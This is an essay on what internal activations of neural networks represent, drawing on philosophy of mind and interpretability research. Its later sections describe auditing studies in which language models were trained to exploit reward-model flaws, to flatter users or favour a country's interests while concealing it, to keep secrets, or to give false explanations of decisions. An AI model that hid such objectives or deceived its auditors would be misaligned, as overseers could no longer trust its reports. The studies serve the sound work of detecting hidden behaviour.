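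Averaging over prompts probably also hides some of what the features do. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one context. But a pointer-like feature, which favours a different word each time, would have almost no average effect on any single word. The method should therefore work best for states that correspond to a word, and its readout could miss a state that carries out an operation, even if the model depends on it heavily.

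### Categories without a human name

All these methods describe features in words, so they work only as well as the network's categories match ours. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that aren't. Image classifiers, for example, can rely on fine textures that help predict what is in a picture but that people don't use to recognise anything.

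We have no general reason to expect a network's features to match human concepts perfectly. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, and the distinctions that help with this needn't be the ones people have named. A network might group plural subjects with phrases like "a number of", because both usually take a plural verb, and treat "the news" separately. We could call this category "plural", but that name would wrongly suggest that it includes "the news". Some states may also make sense only as steps in a computation, like the carried 1 when we add 27 and 15, which isn't a property of either number.

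Human concepts change, however. Freiesleben points out that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. If researchers can describe a network's category well enough to recognise new cases and agree about them, by his definition the category has become a human concept, even if it takes a paragraph to explain. The difficult cases are categories that can't be described much more briefly than by listing their examples.

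Freiesleben's test for representation is close to Harding's criteria of information and use, but he adds that models usually represent concepts only approximately. Labels should still be specific. Someone who calls a feature "plural subject" should be able to say which texts they tested, how often the feature is active without a plural subject, how often it is inactive with one, and what happens to the verb when they remove the feature.

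A feature's label should also include its exceptions. "Plural subject, except 'children' and 'people', which have their own features" is less elegant than "plural subject", but it correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive on "The children". If the feature also responds to "a number of", the label should include that. The network may have no state that corresponds exactly to our word "plural", but a label can still accurately describe the state it does have.

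## Whether training fixes what a state represents

We could know every input that activates a feature, and everything that happens when we remove it, without knowing which of its activations are mistakes. Many philosophers think that there is an answer only because of the system's history. For a neural network, the relevant history would be its training. Applied to networks, the reasoning goes like this:

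1. A representation can be wrong, so something must set the standard that it fails to meet.
2. That standard comes from what the state is for.
3. In a neural network, what a state is for comes from training.

If all of this is right, the content of an activation depends on how the network was trained, so two networks with identical weights could represent different things if they were trained differently. This is a claim about what gives an activation its content, not about how anyone could discover it.

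### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. A heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Teleosemantic theories treat representations similarly. If an animal has a brain state because that state indicated dogs, the state's function is to indicate dogs, and it misrepresents a horse that triggers it in the dark.

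These theories disagree about what exactly a state is for, and the usual example is a toad or a frog. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly flies. It also snaps at a small dark pellet thrown past it.

Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is a classic statement of teleosemantics, looks at the parts of the animal that use the state. Those parts get the toad fed only if what it catches is food, so the state represents food, and the toad has misrepresented the pellet. Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes her as holding that the toad's perceptual states have the function of being reliably caused by small, dark, moving objects, and so represent such objects. On this view, the toad saw the pellet correctly and was only unlucky that it wasn't food.

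Fred Dretske argued that a state can acquire its function through learning within an individual animal's life. If a state happens to indicate something, learning can recruit it to control behaviour, and from then on its function is to indicate that thing. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that this assumes a system already organised so that learning can recruit its states. This is a problem for explaining how the first representations arose in nature, but less of one for neural networks, because engineers supply the organisation.

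Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is the broadest of the four. A system has a *task function* if it robustly produces some outcome and a stabilising process has favoured that outcome. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. A state represents whatever it must correlate with, or correspond to, for us to explain how the system performs that task. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black things because those things were nutritious, so Shea counts catching a pellet as a failure.

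The same disagreement arises over whether the activation at "children" represents a singular subject or a singular verb to come. The earlier layers produce the activation in response to the subject, so a theory like Neander's favours the subject. The later layers predict correctly only if the next verb is singular, so a theory like Millikan's favours the verb. Suppose the activation after "Ten dollars" has the value that usually goes with singular subjects, and the text continues with "is". The activation then misrepresents the noun by Neander's standard but correctly represents the coming verb by Millikan's.

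### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to natural selection to supply functions. At each step, the weights change according to

*new weights = old weights − η × slope of the loss*

The loss measures how badly the network did, and *η* sets the size of each change to the weights. We​ight settings that lower the loss tend to persist. Mutations in nature are random, while training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason this difference should matter, since either process creates a goal and a difference between pursuing it normally and abnormally.

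Training selects weights, but the states in question are activations. An activation would therefore get its function indirectly. Training kept the weights that produce it because activations of that kind helped lower the loss.

To find out what training selected for, we can ask which facts affected the loss. When a language model learns to predict text, its loss is the same cross-entropy used to score probes, with the actual next token as the correct label. The only fact outside the network that affects this loss is which token came next. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that if the most likely continuation is false or incoherent, this training cannot penalize the model for that. He concludes that a model trained only this way has the task of producing probable text.

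Many models then receive further training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. If the people are looking for honest answers, they can reject an answer *because* it is false. Williams therefore thinks such models can acquire tasks that involve telling the truth.

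He illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that nobody has retrained still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has succeeded if its task is to predict text, because people are still writing "Warsaw", but it has failed if its task is to name the capital.

The two kinds of training differ less than this example suggests. Raters who had missed the news would keep rewarding "Warsaw" too. Feedback selects directly for approval, which follows the truth only as far as the raters know or check it. Text also follows the truth to some extent, through what its authors know. Williams is right that raters respond to what an answer means, which the prediction loss does not measure. But feedback from a system that looks up the answer, or runs a program to see whether it works, would be a better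 reason to say that the task is getting things right.

### Is content only a tool for the scientist?

We could reject the argument's first step by denying that states inside a network are right or wrong in themselves. The philosopher Frances Egan, as Wu summarises her, holds that theorists assign mental content to states that don't have it on their own. On this view, we explain a computation by describing the function it computes and the mechanism that computes it. Saying that a state represents a singular subject is a gloss that helps us see why the computation is useful for choosing a verb.

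Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, develops a related idea about neuroscience. Suppose we found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked. We would probably treat some voltages as representing 1 and others 0, and then look for parts that behave like logical operations. We could then use logic as a model of the computer's causal structure, and the model would work equally well whether or not the voltages *really* represent numbers.

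Richmond gives the same account of debates about the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek machine for calculating the movements of the heavens. Researchers have argued over which astronomical relationship its pin-and-slot device represents. He thinks they are arguing about which piece of astronomy makes the best model of the device.

In the same way, saying that a direction represents grammatical number would mean using grammar as a model of part of the network. An "error" would be a place where the network departs from grammar. Training might explain why grammar is such a good model, but it wouldn't have to give the direction a content of its own.

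The main reply is that content helps explain behaviour. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that keeps finding its way to a bird feeder despite new obstacles. The neurological account would differ for each trip, while "it represents where the feeder is and wants to get there" explains them all. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that an algorithmic account could predict everything an AI system does and still miss generalisations, or fail to explain why the system acted.

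But Richmond can accept that these explanations are useful and general, and still ask whether they work by attributing a special property to the brain. A stronger reply would have to show that a state's match with the world helps to cause success, as an accurate map helps someone reach their destination. Even that wouldn't quite settle the question, because we can describe the match as a correlation without using the word "represents".

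Wu raises a different difficulty for Egan's view. Even if theorists supply the content, something must explain why it makes sense to interpret some systems this way and not others. Training might again be part of that explanation, but only as a reason the interpretation is useful. So the argument from error to training depends on a realist view of content, which many interpretability researchers may have no reason to adopt.

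### Content from the state's role

Chalmers thinks the possibility of misrepresentation, one of Harding's criteria, is better seen as a test that any theory of content must pass than as part of what determines content. If so, a theory could explain error without mentioning what states are for.

Conceptual role theories try to explain what a state represents by its place in a computation. On this view, a state represents addition if it takes the system from 2 and 3 to 5, from 4 and 4 to 8, and so on. Chalmers says that theories based on information suit perception, while theories based on use do better with abstract concepts such as addition and democracy.

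In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this approach to language models. They argued that meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so we can't determine it from the training data or objective. On their view, training causes those relations, but the content would be the same if the same relations had come about in another way.

Conceptual role theories have difficulty explaining error. Suppose the network sometimes continues "The man with the children" with "are". This step is as much a part of the state's actual role as the step to "is" in other sentences, so a conceptual role theorist has to say which steps give the state its content and which are errors. Counting only the usual steps, or only those that fit a simple rule, would help, but several rules could still fit in either case, much as several algorithms can match one network.

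Chalmers also notes that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. Swapping left and right in all of a network's internal states, and in everything that follows from them, would not change the relations between those states, so something has to connect at least some of them to the world.

### Content from structure

Perhaps the connection is a resemblance. A map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. On a structural theory, there is a mapping *f* from internal states to things in the world such that

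*a stands in relation R to b inside the system exactly when f(a) stands in relation S to f(b) in the world*

The internal relation need not be the same as the external one. Each place cell in a rat's brain, for instance, is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of the connections corresponds to closeness in space. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues that found a modest correspondence in language models between the similarity of colours and the similarity of the activations their names produced. The models had processed only text.

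In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a serious objection to relying on structure to fix what something represents. Suppose four activations lie in order along a direction, and we take them to represent four cities from west to east. We can also list a spoon, a cloud, Napoleon and the number 7, and define a relation that holds from each item to every later one. This relation has the same structure as "west of" has among the cities, so the activations match these four things as well as they match the cities. We can do the same with any four objects, in any order, and with larger collections.

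We could require a natural relation, such as distance or similarity, rather than a list. This would rule out the spoon and the cloud, but not every unwanted match. The distances between cities are the same on a map and on its mirror image, so they can't determine which way is east. Natural relations can also match by luck, as in Williams's example, where the distances between states of a frog's brain match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy.

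For this reason, most defenders of structural theories require the system to *exploit* the correspondence. Williams splits this into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons might vary slightly in colour in a way that matches something in the world, but the colours would represent nothing if no process in the brain responded to them. Second, the correspondence must help to explain the system's success, which excludes the asteroids.

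There is some evidence for sensitivity in language models. Merullo and colleagues found that some models answered questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to an activation. They extracted the vector from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw". When they added it to an activation for China, the model moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that models may compute such vectors by comparing countries with capitals in the prompt, though he calls this extension somewhat speculative.

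The other condition relies on the argument it was supposed to replace. We can't say whether a correspondence explains success until we know what counts as success, and Williams uses training to determine that. His version of the structural theory therefore gives a different account of how a state relates to what it represents, but it still depends on a task.

### A network that nobody trained

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment challenges any theory that bases content on history. In the version Landau and Keren recount, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate walks and talks like the original, but it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. Teleosemantic theories seem to imply that its brain states represent nothing.

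The equivalent for a network is a computer whose memory happens to fill with the weights of a working language model. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. Copying the file would be different, because the copy's weights would still result from the original's training. The accidental model would answer questions about Poland just as well as the trained one, and every probe and intervention would give the same result on both, so it seems odd to say that only the trained one represents anything.

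Shea accepts part of this conclusion. He says a new Swampman has no settled representations but begins to acquire them as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback, and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Swampman therefore lacks content only temporarily, but a model with fixed weights might lack it permanently unless something else stabilises its behaviour. If people keep running the accidental model because its answers are useful, its success would help it persist, which Shea counts as another source of function.

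A defender of teleosemantics can also say that the accidental model's success is a coincidence. Training adjusted the trained model's states until they fit the world, whereas nothing similar explains the fit in the accidental model. But if we knew the two models had the same weights, we would have equally good reason to expect correct answers from both. So the training history explains how the trained model's states came to match the world, and we may not need it to predict behaviour from that match.

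### Several stages of training, and learning from a prompt

Even if functions come from training, models go through more than one kind of training. Harding notes that pre-training and later tuning can use different objectives and different ways of adjusting the weights. Suppose a direction comes to separate true claims from false ones while the model learns to predict text, and the model is then trained on human feedback to give accurate answers. We have to decide whether the direction keeps its old function, acquires a new one, or has both.

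Biology has similar cases. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and we can reasonably say that a wing feather is now for flying. Similarly, later training could give the direction a new function if training kept or strengthened it because it helped with accuracy. If training merely left the direction alone, we would have less reason to say that it had a new function.

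The stages might also affect different parts of the model. If feedback changed only the later layers, so that they began to use the direction to determine what the model asserts, the direction could gain a new content under a theory like Millikan's. It probably wouldn't under a theory like Neander's, because the layers that produce it would still respond to the same things. The claim that training fixes content therefore doesn't settle what the direction represents unless it specifies which training, and which part of the network that training had to shape.

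Models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without changes to their weights. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes paired with names and asked it to name new codes. In one condition they rotated all the colours, so every code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model's top three answers included the name that fit the rotated scheme 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary names and 13% when the pairings were random.

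The "right" name for a code in the rotated condition depends on the prompt, and no earlier training can have selected for that pairing. But training may have selected for a general ability to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains. Millikan's theory allows for such functions. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching its background, so when the animal sits on a brown that no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin is supposed to turn that brown. Similarly, a state that carries a rule from the prompt could have a content that nobody trained the model to represent.

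### The same weights, trained twice

The Swampman case depends on an enormous coincidence, but two kinds of training could produce identical weights without one. For example, two copies of a network could start from the same random weights and both be trained on questions such as "Is Warsaw the capital of Poland?"

The first network, which we can call the predictor, learns from texts in which each question has a one-word answer. Training increases log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the word in the text. The other network never receives the answers. A checker looks up the facts and gives it a reward of 1 for the true answer and 0 for anything else. Now suppose that the answers in the texts are all true. The rewarded network's expected reward on a question is then

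*p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p*

where *p* is again the probability of the true answer. By a standard rule of calculus,

*slope of p = p × slope of log p*

So the two kinds of training push the weights in the same direction and differ only in how far they push them. If we train on one question at a time, use the exact expected reward, and divide the step size for the rewarded network by *p*, both networks will change identically at every step and end up with the same weights.

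Suppose both networks have a direction along which true claims score high and false ones score low, and swapping the value along this direction changes the answer. The networks have the same activations and the same effects. Their histories differ in what *would* have happened if the texts had been wrong. The predictor would have learned the false answers, while the rewarded network would have learned the true ones regardless. Here is roughly what each theory implies:

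| Theory | Direction in the predictor | Direction in the rewarded network |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what the later layers need in order to succeed | Whether "Yes" comes next in the text | Whether the claim is true |
| Shea: what explains performance of the task function | Whether "Yes" comes next, or truth if tracking it was a means to prediction | Whether the claim is true |
| Neander: what the earlier layers are meant to respond to | Probably features of the wording | Probably the same features |
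| Dretske: what the state indicated by the end of learning | Both truth and the next word, which always went together | The same |
| Conceptual role | Depends on its relations to other states | The same |
| Bare structural correspondence | Anything with a matching structure | The same |
| Content as a scientist's tool | Whichever description best serves the purpose | The same, for the same purpose |

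(Dretske's row follows the short statement of his view that Goldstein and Levinstein give. If we ask *why* learning recruited the state, his view could also distinguish the networks.)

If Poland moves its capital and no text mentions the move, both networks will still answer "Yes" to the question about Warsaw. On Millikan's view, the direction is correct in the predictor and wrong in the rewarded network, although their activations are identical.

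The qualification in Shea's row matters for real language models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system trained to predict text may represent the world as a means to that end. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help it predict a physics textbook. Williams imagines a model imitating someone who is bad at geography. It might first represent the correct capital and then change its answer to a wrong one. The whole model's task would be to predict text, but one of its states could have the function of tracking the truth. So even if a direction's content depends on training, we can't infer that content from the training objective.

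The difference in content does not seem to help us predict anything. The two networks will give the same answer to every prompt. If training resumed after the capital moved, they would diverge, because the checker would reflect the move before the texts did. But that divergence would come from the training signals. If we swapped the signals, the network trained to predict text would start to follow the checker, and the one trained by reward would follow the texts.

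A teleosemanticist can reply that the difference is meant to explain why each network acquired the direction and to determine whether an answer is a success or a failure, not to predict behaviour. This reply keeps the historical notion of content coherent. But the thought experiment gives researchers who want to know what a direction does a good reason to prefer a notion of content that depends only on how the network works now.

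### Words or the world

The next-word reading in the table raises the broader question of whether language models represent only text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages it intercepts. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but has never encountered a coconut. They argue that the octopus does not understand the messages, and that the same is true of a system trained only on text.

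Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's states do have a causal connection to coconuts, through people who saw coconuts and wrote about them. They add that representation doesn't always require direct causation. A barometer can represent a coming storm though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because both depend on a drop in pressure. A capable octopus could also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

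Williams is more cautious about the causal connection, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come. He also warns that a match between activations and the world could be a by-product of tracking words. The statistics of colour words resemble the relations between colours, so a model that tracked only the words would end up with states that resembled the colours too.

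He proposes an experiment to separate the two. Texts often mention Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria, though neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to more closely match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur together most often. The set of pairs that improves performance more would be the better candidate for what the model represents. Performance would mean predicting probable text for a model trained only on text, and giving true answers for one trained to be accurate.

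A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues did part of this by altering activations along directions that predicted latitude and longitude. Moving the activations away from a city's true location made the models worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had learned only from text prediction, so he thinks the researchers should have scored the answers by their probability rather than their truth. The researchers also didn't test a rival structure based on which words occur together. The result shows that the models use these directions, but not that they use them as a map of the Earth.

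Williams says that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a similar conclusion about how text prediction and human feedback give models different tasks. They also agree that a structural match is not enough by itself. On this approach, a model that has only processed text could still represent the world if training selected its states for getting the world right, or if getting the world right helped it predict text.

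Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) starts with an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Part of the bank's answer is that SmartCredit trained on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With different training data, the same starting program might have learned to evaluate people's political affiliation.

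Cappelen and Dever defend *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system, and argue that existing versions are too closely modelled on humans. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs mean "high risk" because of their causal history. As with human feedback, though, the training rewarded agreement with the assessors, so we would need a further reason to say that 550 represents Lucie's creditworthiness and not what an assessor would have thought of it. Lucie also asks what a number in the middle of the network represents, which the history of the output doesn't explain.

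According to externalism, identical systems can represent different things even when their training objectives are the same. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ rather than H₂O. Language models trained on identical texts on the two planets could have identical weights and still have states that represent different liquids.

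Chalmers suggests that interpreters could deal with this by including facts about the environment among their evidence, or by describing *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states. The narrow content in both models might be "the clear liquid around here". Interpreters could also use facts about the environment where they are available and narrow content elsewhere. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. It would also be the same in the predictor and the rewarded network, so someone who adopts it can accept that history affects another kind of content and still try to read narrow content from the network itself.

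He still finds it hard to say whether language models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, because the models are initially trained to predict words.

### Choosing the task ourselves

Harding avoids much of this by stipulating the task and asking only what an activation represents relative to that task. She connects this to Shea's task functions and suggests they are easier to specify for trained models than for animals, because training optimises an explicit objective. She also accepts that her approach could be a kind of "representational pragmatism", a term she takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao.

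Once the researcher chooses a task, the tests don't depend on the network's history, so they would give the same result for the predictor, the rewarded network and a model that appeared by accident. But then the researcher's choice determines what a state represents, which training was supposed to do.

Suppose Poland's capital has secretly moved to Kraków, but a model still assigns a probability of 95% to Warsaw being the capital and 1% to Kraków. We intervene so that an activation represents the new capital, and the probabilities change to 5% and 90%. The loss falls from 6.6 bits to about 0.15 if the task is to give the true answer, but rises from about 0.07 bits to 4.3 if the task is to predict what people write, which is still Warsaw. The activation therefore passes Harding's test for misrepresentation on the first task and fails it on the second.

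Williams prefers to look for a task that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, while Yetman objects to tying representation to a single task. Yetman's objection is strongest when the task is narrow or contrived, and weaker when the same information is useful for many tasks. For example, a model could use a direction for truth to answer questions honestly, write dialogue for a liar and grade an exam. A false answer is a failure on the first task and a success on the second, but the model would do worse on each task without information about which claims are true. The claim that the direction carries usable information about truth would therefore hold for all three.

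Harding's approach therefore lets researchers say what they count as a wrong activation and test claims that depend on that choice, but it doesn't explain what makes an activation wrong independently of anyone's purposes. Finding that an activation represents a claim as true when the model answers factual questions is more limited than finding that it represents truth in general. Researchers can extend the limited finding by repeating the tests on other tasks, including some where the right output is a false statement.

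## Whether an interpreter needs to know the training

Harding's tests start from a task that the researcher stipulates. But someone who downloads a network's weights may not know what its developers trained it to do, and few companies publish their training data. If reading activations required that information, interpretability would be much less useful.

Theories of content don't settle whether an interpreter needs to know the training, since an interpreter might read an activation correctly without knowing what gave it its content. The answer depends largely on what information the interpreter has. One interpreter might be able to record and change every number inside the network without knowing what the inputs and outputs are. Another might also know that they are English text, and understand English. A third might also have the training data and objective.

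### Swapping words throughout the training text

A thought experiment shows what we can't determine from a language model's activations alone. Suppose we swap every singular word with its plural in all the text the model will learn from, so that "The man with the children is" becomes "The men with the child are".

Before training, the model has a table of random numbers in which it looks up each word, and another table that turns the last activation into a score for each word. We swap the rows of both tables to match. Write *π(w)* for the word that replaces *w*, *E* for the input table and *U* for the output table. Then

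*E′[π(w)] = E[w]* and *U′[π(w)] = U[w]*

All the other starting weights stay the same, and so does the order of the texts.

If we train one model on the original text and another on the swapped text, both look up the same numbers for the first sentence, so all their activations are the same. The second model gives "are" the score that the first gives "is". Since "are" is the correct next word in the swapped text, the loss is the same too. Training therefore changes the inner weights of both models identically, and it changes the row for "man" in the first model exactly as it changes the row for "men" in the second. The models still match after this step and, by the same reasoning, after every later one (ignoring rounding). The swapped starting tables are as likely as the original ones, because the starting values are random.

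At the end of training, the activation at "children" in "The man with the children" is identical to the activation at "child" in "The men with the child". An interpreter who sees only the activations can't tell whether the subject is singular or plural. Interventions won't help, because the inner weights are identical and respond in the same way. Swapping "man" with "seventeen" would have given the same result.

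One might object that the swapped text is only English in code. If everyone who writes "men" means one man, then the subject is singular in both models, and the identical activations have the same content. This objection doesn't apply if the words keep their meanings and the world differs. On a mirror image of the Earth, most people would be left-handed and the British would drive on the right. Its books, in ordinary English, would have "left" where ours have "right" (setting aside the "right" that means "correct"). A model trained on those books and a model trained on ours could match in the way described, and one would have an activation for left where the other has an activation for right.

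A good codebreaker who doesn't know what a model's inputs mean might still make progress by using facts about its training data. The vector that the model looks up most often is probably "the", and if one of two opposite directions is associated with the hand most people write with, it is probably "right". These guesses rely on knowing that the training text was English and came from our Earth, where most people write with their right hand.

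Both models learned to predict the next word, so the argument doesn't show that an interpreter needs to know the objective. To show that, we would have to vary the objective while keeping the activations, the words and their meanings the same. The predictor and the rewarded network, which had identical weights, differ in this way. But their activations differ in content only if a theory like Millikan's is right, whereas an interpreter needs to know what the words mean whether or not we accept such a theory.

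### Where interpreters bring in the meaning

Interpreters nearly always know what the inputs and outputs mean, and they use this knowledge so early that it is easy to overlook. In Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network for shapes and faces, the weights treat the two pairs of inputs alike. The units *h₃* and *h₄* detect matching faces only because we feed the faces into the last two inputs. If we fed the shapes into those inputs instead, the same units would detect matching shapes.

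A probe's interpretation comes from the labels used to train it. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, trained a small network on 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece an expert would move next. It was right 37% of the time on new positions. Allen then trained probes, which are classifiers, to read other properties from the network's activations, such as whether white was ahead in material. The labels for these properties came from the boards and had no direct relation to what the network was trained to predict, so the probes didn't use the network's training objective.

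They did depend on how Allen had prepared the boards. Whenever black was to move, Allen flipped the board and reversed the colours, so "white" always meant the player about to move. Someone who took the label literally would misread the activations for every position in which black was really to move. Understanding the inputs can therefore require knowing something about how the training data were made, even if the objective doesn't matter.

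(The probes themselves are weak evidence that the network represents material. White was ahead in 76% of positions, and the linear probe was 77% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it caught with how many of its positive answers were right, was 0.86. Answering "white is ahead" every time would also give 2 × 0.76 / 1.76 ≈ 0.86.)

A language model names sparse autoencoder features by reading English passages, and the Jacobian lens uses the vocabulary of the model being studied. Without these words, neither method could distinguish the original library from the mirrored one.

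### A microprocessor with its design set aside

An interpreter who knows what the inputs and outputs mean may still fail to work out what happens in between. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely, from single transistors up to the circuits that add numbers. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal what they already knew about its design.

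In one experiment, they forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Some of those 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, but they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

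Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose switching varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the five they display is directly related to brightness. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns over time. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and found matches to the chip's clock and to the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The matches were real, but Jonas and Kording couldn't have named the patterns without the list of signals.

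Jonas and Kording say that better theories would most obviously have helped, because they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. They also say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled the code the chip was running. A researcher who made the chip do only additions would have had a much better chance of finding the adder, even without any record of the design process. The study therefore shows how little a researcher can learn from even a complete recording without good hypotheses and well-chosen inputs. It is weaker evidence that an interpreter needs to know the system's history.

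### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can also build a neural network that runs an algorithm they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and others released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler sets the weights without training, researchers know which activations carry which of the program's variables and can check whether an interpretability method finds them. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, from 2024, partly addresses this by training small transformers until swapping their activations has the same effects as swapping the matching variables in a chosen algorithm.

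These benchmarks hide only the intermediate steps of the computation. Someone using a circuit-finding method normally starts with examples of the task and the correct answers, so they already know the inputs, the outputs and what both mean.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the investigators don't know what the model was trained to do either. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training on human feedback. They first trained the language model on invented documents describing many such flaws, then rewarded it in further training for exploiting some of them. Four teams that didn't know about this training tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

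Those three teams had both the model's weights and its training data. The team that failed had neither and could only send the model messages. No team had the weights without the data, so we can't tell from the game whether looking inside the model would have been enough. The data must have helped a great deal, since some of the documents described the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training against confessing, which produced 56 models. They didn't give the agent the training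 data, but they told it in its instructions that there was a planted behaviour to find, and they allowed it ten guesses.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tools had another model write varied prompts for the target, and the success rate was 58% when those prompts asked the target to continue raw text. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points.

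Some of the best methods worked by getting the model to produce text like its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the activation-based tools exposed this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in its training data. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 out of 16 runs, even though it started without the training record.

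A model can also learn something that its training record doesn't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. Searching the data would not have found the word, but prompting and methods that read the activations both did. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds two more kinds of secret-keeping model, one of which has learned the user's gender but doesn't reveal it when asked.

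The investigators in these games at least know there is something to find. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to conclude that a model was normal. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been given a hidden objective. The model gave false confessions in four answers, and an investigator who expected to find a secret could easily have believed them.

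### How much knowing the form of the answer is worth

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare looking inside a model with knowing something about its training. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model had its own hidden rule, a decision tree using one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation that mentioned only irrelevant facts, and some to give no explanation.

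An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the rest. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
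| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| That the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching estimates each fact's contribution to the decision from how sensitive the output is to that fact. It was the most accurate method when the model gave no explanation or a false one. Most of the other activation-based methods added nothing. Zhong and colleagues, who knew exactly which facts the models used, found that these methods' scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. The methods could again decode a fact without showing that the model used it. For instance, they could detect that a car's colour was in the prompt, but not whether colour affected the decision.

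The bottom row of the table comes from a simple program that used nothing from inside the model. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. Because it was designed with knowledge of the kind of rule the models had learned, it came within about three points of the best internal method, and matched it when the explanations were false. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the other rows used a language model to guess the rule, but knowing this one fact about the training helped about as much as having access to the activations.

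### From competent behaviour to inner structure

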